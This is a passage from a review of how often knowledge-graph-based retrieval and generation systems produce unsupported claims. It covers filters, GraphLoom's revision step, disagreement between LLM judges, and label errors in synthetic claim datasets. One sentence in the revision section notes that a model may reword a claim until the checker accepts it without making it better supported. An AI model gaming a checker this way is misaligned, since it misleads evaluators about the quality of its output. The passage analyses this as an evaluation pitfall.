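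Labelling errors distort the estimate most when the true rate is low. Suppose an annotator mislabels 5% of claims in each direction. A true rate of 25% then appears as 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 27.5%, which is tolerable, but a true rate of 5% appears as 9.5%, nearly double. A reported rate of 2% or 3% therefore means little unless the labels are much more accurate than in this example.

Reporting the rate under both readings of the disputed claims shows the effect of disagreement. If annotators agree that 80 of 400 claims are unsupported and 280 are supported, but are divided over the other 40, the unsupported rate is between 20% and 30%. Labelling 1,600 claims instead would halve the sampling error, from about 4 percentage points either side to about 2, but only clearer rules or better evidence could narrow the ten-point range caused by the disputed claims.

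### Choosing a filter

Many developers want to remove unsupported claims as well as count them. The simplest filter deletes whatever the checker flags. These are the results for the 517 VeriTrail claims:

| | No filter | Failure limit 1 | Failure limit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims kept | 517 | 310 | 433 |
| Unsupported claims among those kept | 127 (25%) | 13 (4%) | 56 (13%) |
| Supported claims discarded | 0 | 93 (24%) | 13 (3%) |

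Lowering the limit from three to one removes another 43 unsupported claims but also discards another 80 supported ones. The stricter filter is worth using if letting through one unsupported claim is at least twice as bad as losing one supported claim. That is probably true for medical advice and for test claims that a developer can generate by the thousand, but it may not be for a report whose readers need complete coverage.

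A strict filter that makes sense for a poor generator can discard too many supported claims from a good one. If only 5% of the claims were unsupported and VeriTrail's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, a limit of one would leave 0.7% unsupported, compared with 2.3% for a limit of three. But the stricter limit would discard about 12 supported claims for each extra unsupported claim it removed, instead of two.

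Where accuracy matters, people can review the flagged claims instead of deleting them. With a limit of one, they would read 207 claims instead of all 517. If they made no mistakes, they would keep the 93 flagged claims that are supported, and 13 of the 403 remaining claims, about 3%, would be unsupported.

Deleting every flagged claim from a test set may also leave mostly easy ones, because checkers often reject valid claims that combine facts from different places. Comparing the number of links per claim before and after filtering would show whether this has happened.

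In connected text, deleting a sentence can also make the next one misleading if it relied on a date or condition in the deleted sentence. For example, deleting "Tessio moved its head office to Oslo in 2018" from an account of Dell's career could leave readers thinking that she joined the company in Oslo.

### Revising instead of deleting

Revision keeps the supported part of a claim and changes the rest. If the source doesn't support "in Oslo", for example, "Dell joined Tessio in Oslo in 2015" becomes "Dell joined Tessio in 2015". *GraphLoom* (Ali, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises answers to questions about images, tables and text in this way. The system builds a small graph for each question's material, adds general knowledge from existing graphs and selects the most useful triples for the model to use.

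After the model drafts an answer, GraphLoom splits it into claims. An NLI classifier based on DeBERTa-v3 compares each claim with the retrieved triples, a description of the image and any available text. If a claim scores below 0.7, the system retrieves more triples about it and prompts the model to rewrite only the unsupported words.

Ali and colleagues scored the finished answers with a different checker, MiniCheck. On MultiModalQA, a set of questions that combine text, tables and images, revision lowered the share of unsupported claims from 13.9% to 10.5%, a reduction of about a quarter. The share of exactly correct answers barely changed, at 54.7% without revision and 55.2% with it. Selecting the evidence well seems to matter more than revision, since removing the component that ranks evidence by reliability raised the share of unsupported claims to 17.3%.

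Using DeBERTa-v3 to score the answers as well would have made revision look better than it was. A claim that the classifier wrongly accepts escapes revision, then passes again when the same classifier scores the result. In the VeriTrail figures, 13% of the claims that remain after deleting everything flagged with a limit of three are unsupported, but running the same check again would find almost nothing wrong. During revision, the model may also reword a claim until the checker accepts it, without making it better supported.

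A second checker reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One version of MiniCheck is itself built on a DeBERTa model, and both checkers may miss the same plausible details. Ali and colleagues therefore had three researchers judge 300 outputs from each system. The researchers found 68.5% of GraphLoom's outputs free of hallucination, compared with 61.0% for a simpler version that gave the model its evidence as plain text. These ratings support the ranking, but they can't confirm the 10.5% because they are shares of whole outputs.

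The 10.5% figure needs some caution because it is unclear exactly which claims it covers. Ali and colleagues give it both for MultiModalQA alone and for a sample from three datasets. The premise also combined the retrieved graph with the other input evidence, including a model-written image description. If the description mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, a claim about the dog counts as supported.

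Revision can also lower the rate by making answers vaguer. "Dell joined a company" is more likely to be supported than "Dell joined Tessio in 2015" but much less useful. An evaluator should therefore report how many claims the answers contain before and after revision, and have people check a random sample of the revised text against the original documents.

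## Error rates measured in automatic pipelines

Two studies had people compare graph-based answers with source documents, and both found that more than a quarter of what they checked was unsupported. In the VeriTrail test, 26% of GraphRAG's claims about the news were unsupported. In the other study, on company filings, the figure was 32%, but it counts whole answers rather than individual claims, and the answers came from pages where a filter had already found a problem. In most other measurements, a language model judged the text by comparing it only with what the system had retrieved.

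### Answers about company filings

*FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested short answers about the annual reports that large American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, extracted triples from each page. It then received the page with five to seven of those triples and wrote questions and answers, naming the triple and lines of text it used for each answer.

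Nine in-house AI researchers and engineers reviewed the results, one person per answer. They rejected 242 of 755 answers, or 32%.

The choice of pages probably raised that figure. The model had written about 5,000 questions and answers, and an automatic filter had marked some as poor. To collect more difficult cases, Kumar and colleagues chose 300 pages with at least one marked answer. Those pages had 1,302 of the answers. If the reviewed answers are typical of these pages and every answer on the other pages is sound, the rate for all 5,000 is about 8% (0.32 × 1,302 ÷ 5,000). If the other pages are just as bad, it is 32%. The pipeline's real rate is probably in between.

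The rules were also strict. An answer needed support from both the page and the triple, so a correct answer failed if its triple had the wrong value. An answer also failed if it left out a unit that the page gave, such as "million". Checking against the page alone would have produced fewer failures.

Errors in the graph can also make the checker wrong. Kumar and colleagues ran several automatic checkers on the same answers, first with only the page as evidence and then with the triples added. Adding the triples corrected 20 of Qwen3's verdicts but made 93 correct ones wrong. The most common fault was a triple with the wrong date or period, and the language-model judges tended to follow the triple when it conflicted with the text. With the triples, the checkers' F1 scores for recognising supported answers were 0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.81 for accepting every answer. Leaving the triples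 out of the checker's prompt is therefore safer when measuring support in the source.

Accuracy figures for similar systems measure whether answers are correct, so they are not comparable to rates of source support. In *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), GPT-5.4 used a graph to answer 150 questions about company filings, and GPT-5.5 compared its answers with reference answers and accepted 123. The other 18% were incorrect but not necessarily unsupported, since an answer can follow from the graph even when the graph lacks the right number.

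### Questions that need several links

Aircraft software has to meet requirements that derive from one another, and engineers must be able to trace each one to its origin and its tests. In *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026) compared systems that answer questions about these chains of requirements. GPT-5.4 wrote the test's 1,132 invented requirements and also answered the questions.

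The study includes a system called GraphRAG, which is simpler than Microsoft's GraphRAG and writes no community reports. It finds eight requirements similar to the question, follows links from them for up to two steps, and puts up to 15 requirements in the prompt.

Two judges, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, gave each answer a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the retrieved text supported it. The table shows the share of GraphRAG answers that failed, by the number of links (hops) the question required. Akarsu and colleagues also changed the embedding model, which converts text into numbers so software can find similar passages, and repeated the test on Wikipedia passages.

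| Documents and embedding model | Judge | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 or more hops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements, e5-small | GPT-5.4 | 26% | 36% | 60% |
| Requirements, e5-small | GPT-4.1 | 22% | 18% | 67% |
| Requirements, text-embedding-3-small | GPT-5.4 | 48% | 45% | 60% |
| Requirements, text-embedding-3-small | GPT-4.1 | 4% | 14% | 80% |
| Wikipedia, text-embedding-3-small | GPT-5.4 | 58% | 46% | 42% |
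| Wikipedia, text-embedding-3-small | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 12% | 20% |

The Wikipedia questions are harder than the column headings suggest, because they needed two, three and four hops.

On the requirements, longer chains clearly led to more failures in three of the four rows, the exception being GPT-5.4 with the second embedding model. But each row covers only 60 answers. The percentages are consistent with groups of 23, 22 and 15 answers, so 60% in the last column means nine out of 15, with a 95% interval of 36% to 80%.

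Akarsu and colleagues judged a second batch of requirements answers eleven weeks later. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the failure rate again rose with the number of hops, from 29% to 80% with one embedding model and from 21% to 100% with the other. This pattern did not appear with GPT-4.1 as the judge, because by then it was accepting 93% to 95% of all the answers it judged.

Wikipedia showed no comparable collapse. GPT-5.4 found fewer failures on longer chains, though chance could explain the decline, and GPT-4.1 found a modest increase.

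Akarsu and colleagues suggest that links between requirements bring in material from other parts of the software that conflicts with the question, whereas linked Wikipedia passages stay on topic. Missing evidence may also contribute, because a model without the last link in a chain may guess it. The system found 87% of the relevant passages on Wikipedia but only 68% to 72% of the relevant requirements. Retrieval was unusually easy on Wikipedia because the researchers had added links only between passages that a question needed.

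Disagreement between the judges makes all of these rates uncertain. On 600 Wikipedia answers from three systems, the two models gave the same verdict only 48% of the time, about what chance would produce. When GPT-5.4 judged the same 300 answers twice within a day, it changed only 12% of its verdicts, but after eleven weeks it changed 44%. GPT-4.1 changed about half of its verdicts over the same period, and its acceptance rate rose by 41 percentage points, although the researchers had specified fixed versions of both models. To test whether a system has improved since the last test, an evaluator should therefore have the judge assess the old and new answers together.

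### Reports on gene sets

Biologists often start with a list of genes that are unusually active or inactive in a disease and look for the biological processes those genes share. *Automated Enrichment Analysis with GraphRAG* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes GBOR-RAG, which automates this search and writes a report on the results. Its graph links 33,199 terms, such as pathways and diseases, to 20,604 genes. The links come from seven existing databases, so the paper's test doesn't cover errors made when a language model extracts a graph from documents.

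For each list of genes, the software selects a small connected part of the graph, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the report from it. Li and colleagues compared GBOR-RAG with two earlier systems on 42 sets of gene data. GPT-5 mini judged each claim against the evidence each system had given its own model.

| System | Evidence per report, in tokens | Claims per report | Unsupported claims per report | Average unsupported rate |
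| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GBOR-RAG | 1,190 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 10% |
| GeneAgent | 32,330 | 19.9 | 6.0 | 29% |
| MAPA | 800 | 20.5 | 14.7 | 71% |

Li and colleagues report the first result as a faithfulness of 0.90, the average of the rates for 42 reports. A report with three claims therefore counts as much as one with twenty. Pooling the claims gives about 52 unsupported out of 394, or 13%. This is higher than the 10% implied by the average because reports with more claims tended to have a larger share of unsupported ones.

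The comparison favours systems that record their evidence fully. If MAPA's model wrote something true about a gene from its training, the claim failed unless it also followed from the 800 tokens of evidence. MAPA's result also covers only some of the 42 datasets, because one of its steps didn't apply to the rest. GBOR-RAG's model was instructed to base every statement on the evidence, and its reports contained about half as many claims. Some of its advantage may come from those differences rather than the graph.

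Ratings by the judge, GPT-5 mini, correlated with human ratings at 0.53 for the selected graphs and 0.69 for the finished reports. Li and colleagues give no such comparison for its labels on individual claims. If GPT-5 mini misses plausible additions as often as the judges in the WebNLG benchmark did, the 10% figure is too low.

### Claims written for datasets

Developers who need thousands of test claims often have a model write them from paths in a knowledge graph. Each claim gets the label "supported" because its path came from the source document, so nobody has to compare the finished claim with that document.

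In SynClaimEval, which follows the method in *FactCG*, one path through a knowledge graph runs from the budget for US senators' offices to staff pay, then to "90%" and finally to "largest category". From this path, GPT-4o wrote that staff pay is the largest category of spending under this budget, at about 90%. The summary used to build the graph includes both facts, so it supports the claim.

Such claims can be wrong because the prompt requires GPT-4o to mention every entity on the path in a single claim. If the path runs from Mara Dell to Tessio to Bergen, and the last relation is given only as "linked to", the model might write that Dell joined Tessio's Bergen office, and the claim would still be labelled "supported". GPT-4o also receives the summary, which should prevent some of these errors, but not those already in the summary.

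Labels on deliberately faulty claims can be wrong too. Elaraby and Maheswari cut their documents to about 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, so a relation that the model added to make a claim unverifiable could appear in the part they removed. The label would then be correct only for the shortened document.

Elaraby and Maheswari generated about 24,700 claims from graphs of entities, across all three document lengths, but do not report checking whether the documents support them. Human annotators checked claims written directly from summaries and rejected five of the 180 labelled as supported (2.8%). GPT-4o reviewed claims of the same kind, which it had also written, and rejected between 0% and 12% of the supported ones, depending on the type of document and its length.

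For each supported claim, the model also explained why the document supported it, and these explanations provide some indirect evidence. Elaraby and Maheswari took 100 explanations from each method, split them into single facts and checked each fact against the document.

| How the model wrote the claim | Facts that failed, shortest documents | Facts that failed, longest documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
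| Directly from the summary | 14% | 11% |
| From a graph of entities | 19% | 12% |
| From a graph of arguments | 6% | 9% |

These aren't error rates for the claims, because an explanation can add a false detail to a sound claim. Still, the explanations from entity graphs were the least reliable at both lengths, which is a good reason not to assume that the 2.8% also applies to claims from those graphs. Checking would take little work, since a careful reading of 200 randomly chosen claims would estimate a true error rate of 5% to within about three percentage points.

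*Clearing the FoG* (2026) includes a human check of paths, but for questions rather than claims. The researchers listed the paths that led from an entity in the question to the answer, then had a language model accept those that met every condition in the question. Three graduate annotators judged 100 accepted and 100 rejected paths without seeing the model's decisions. The published results imply that six of the accepted paths were wrong and eight of the rejected ones were right.

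The filter's precision was therefore 94%. Its recall, the share of good paths that it kept, was 92%, but that figure depends on the sample having equal numbers of accepted and rejected paths. If the filter rejects ten paths for each one it accepts, it would discard 80 good paths for every 94 it kept, and recall would fall to 54%. A developer who filters graph-based claims this way could lose many valid ones without noticing. The check also assumed that the graph was correct, so it would not reveal a path that fits the question but contains a false triple.

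### Collections that pair graphs with text

Developers also train models on large collections of existing text that software has matched, often loosely, with triples from a knowledge graph. The software behind *EventNarrative* (2021), which has 224,428 pairs, keeps a sentence if at least two of its entities are in the graph. "Mara Dell founded Orvane after a quarrel with her brother" would pass if the graph included Dell and Orvane, even if it contained nothing about the quarrel.

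He and colleagues had two annotators count the mismatches in three of these collections and in PlanGTG, the dataset the team had built to train Llama 2. The mismatches were either extra items, which are in the text but not in the graph, or missing items, which are in the graph but not in the text.

| Average per pair | Extra entities | Extra relations | Missing entities | Missing relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
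| TekGen | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EventNarrative | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GraphNarrative | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| PlanGTG | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

These numbers are averages per pair, so TekGen's 0.92 doesn't mean that 92% of its texts or claims are unsupported. It could come from one extra relation each in 92% of the texts, or from nine extra relations each in about a tenth of them.

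Converting such a count into a rate requires the number of relations in the texts. PlanGTG's graphs have 5.48 triples on average. If each triple gives the text one relation, a typical text has about 5.9 relations, including the 0.42 that the graph doesn't support, so about 7% are unsupported. In texts with only two relations from the graph, the same 0.42 would be about 17%. The collections can therefore rank differently by rate than by count.

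The annotators may also have counted strictly, since in He and colleagues' other test even the human-written WebNLG texts had nearly as many extra items as the GraphNarrative texts.

Priyanka and colleagues cite measurements of another collection, GenWiki, in which 58.1% of the triples don't appear in the text and 65.1% of the text is "unguessable" from the graph. Neither figure can be compared with a count per pair.

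To match graphs and text more closely, *Ontology-Free General-Domain Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation Dataset Synthesis* (2024) starts with the text, has a language model write a graph for it, and then filters the pairs automatically. For PlanGTG, He and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 rewrite the text to fit the graph, which can add claims that the original text doesn't support. In one example, the original sentence describes something that C.S. Wright named after Professor McLennan, a physicist at Toronto University. Its triple is (C.S. Wright, institution, Toronto University), and GPT-3.5 rewrote the sentence as "C.S. Wright is affiliated with Toronto University".

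The new text matches the triple exactly, so counting mismatches would not reveal an error. But most readers of the original sentence would take McLennan to be the physicist at Toronto, and it doesn't name Wright's university. GPT-3.5 then extended the graphs by adding triples one at a time, so most of PlanGTG's facts don't come from a source document.

### Comparing the figures

The table brings together the main rates for text and triples. The mismatch counts are left out because they aren't rates.

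| What the system produced | Premise | Unit | Judge | Sample | Unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphRAG answers about news, GPT-4o (2025) | All source articles | Claim | People | 560 claims | 26% |
| Answers about company filings, Qwen3 (2026) | Source page and triple | Answer | People | 755 answers from selected pages | 32% |
| Answers about aircraft requirements, GPT-5.4 with e5-small (2026) | Retrieved text | Answer | GPT-5.4 | 60 answers | 38% |
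| The same requirements answers | Retrieved text | Answer | GPT-4.1 | 60 answers | 32% |
| Answers from Wikipedia, GPT-5.4 (2026) | Retrieved text | Answer | GPT-5.4 | 200 answers | 49% |
| The same Wikipedia answers | Retrieved text | Answer | GPT-4.1 | 200 answers | 13% |
| Gene-set reports, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Retrieved part of the graph | Claim | GPT-5 mini | About 394 claims | 13% pooled, 10% averaged |
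| Rare-disease answers, GPT-4.1 (2026) | Cited abstract | Cited claim | GPT-4.1 | 200 claims | 47% |
| GraphLoom answers (2026) | Retrieved graph and other evidence | Claim | MiniCheck | Unclear | 10.5% |
| GraphLoom answers (2026) | Evidence, including images | Answer | People | 300 answers | 31.5% |
| WebNLG texts, Nemotron-3-Ultra (2026) | Graph | Text | People | 110 texts | 8% |
| WebNLG texts, T5-large (2026) | Graph | Text | People | 110 texts | 13% |
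| Triples from climate papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2026) | Quoted passage | Triple | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38,386 triples | 6% |
| SynClaimEval claims from summaries, GPT-4o (2025) | Source document | Claim | People | 180 claims | 3% |
| SynClaimEval claims from entity graphs, GPT-4o (2025) | None | Claim | Nobody | None of about 24,700 | Not measured |

An error rate can be many times higher when it counts answers instead of claims. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measured both rates for systems that answer legal questions without a graph. On 149 questions about European data protection law, the best GPT-5 system had unsupported content in 1.5% of its claims and 20.1% of its answers. Its answers averaged 18 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 24% of answers would contain an unsupported claim, so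 the two figures describe much the same performance. Likewise, the 32% rate for company filings, which counts answers, isn't worse than GraphRAG's 26%, which counts claims. GraphRAG's answers averaged 28 claims, so nearly every answer probably contained at least one unsupported claim.

Differences in the text that claims were checked against may explain most of the gap between GraphRAG's 26% and the gene-set reports' 13%. VeriTrail attributed about 35% of GraphRAG's errors to the partial and final answers, and the rest to texts written before anyone asked a question. If that split is right, checking the same claims only against the stored reports would have found about 9% of them unsupported (0.35 × 26%). The estimate is rough because VeriTrail inferred where the errors began, and some claims may have support in the articles but not in the reports.

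The error rate for the same Wikipedia answers was 13% or 49%, depending on the judge. Which labels count as errors matters just as much for the rare-disease answers, where counting only contradictions would give 1% instead of 47%.

A rate described as stricter may not count a subset of the claims counted by the looser one. Das and colleagues report one rate that counts only contradicted claims and another that also counts neutral claims. For the same GPT-5 system on French-language civil law, the first rate is 6.1% and the second is 1.2%. The first could not be higher if both used the same labels and premise, so they must come from different comparisons.

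Differences between systems are easier to trust when one study measures both in the same way. Ali and colleagues used the same prompts, claim-splitting method and checker for GraphLoom and an older system, SKURG. MiniCheck classified 10.5% of GraphLoom's claims as unsupported, compared with 20.3% of SKURG's. People found hallucinations in 31.5% of GraphLoom's answers and 50.2% of SKURG's. Because GraphLoom's rate was much lower on both measures, most of the difference probably reflects the systems themselves. The gap between the two WebNLG models, by contrast, could be due to chance.
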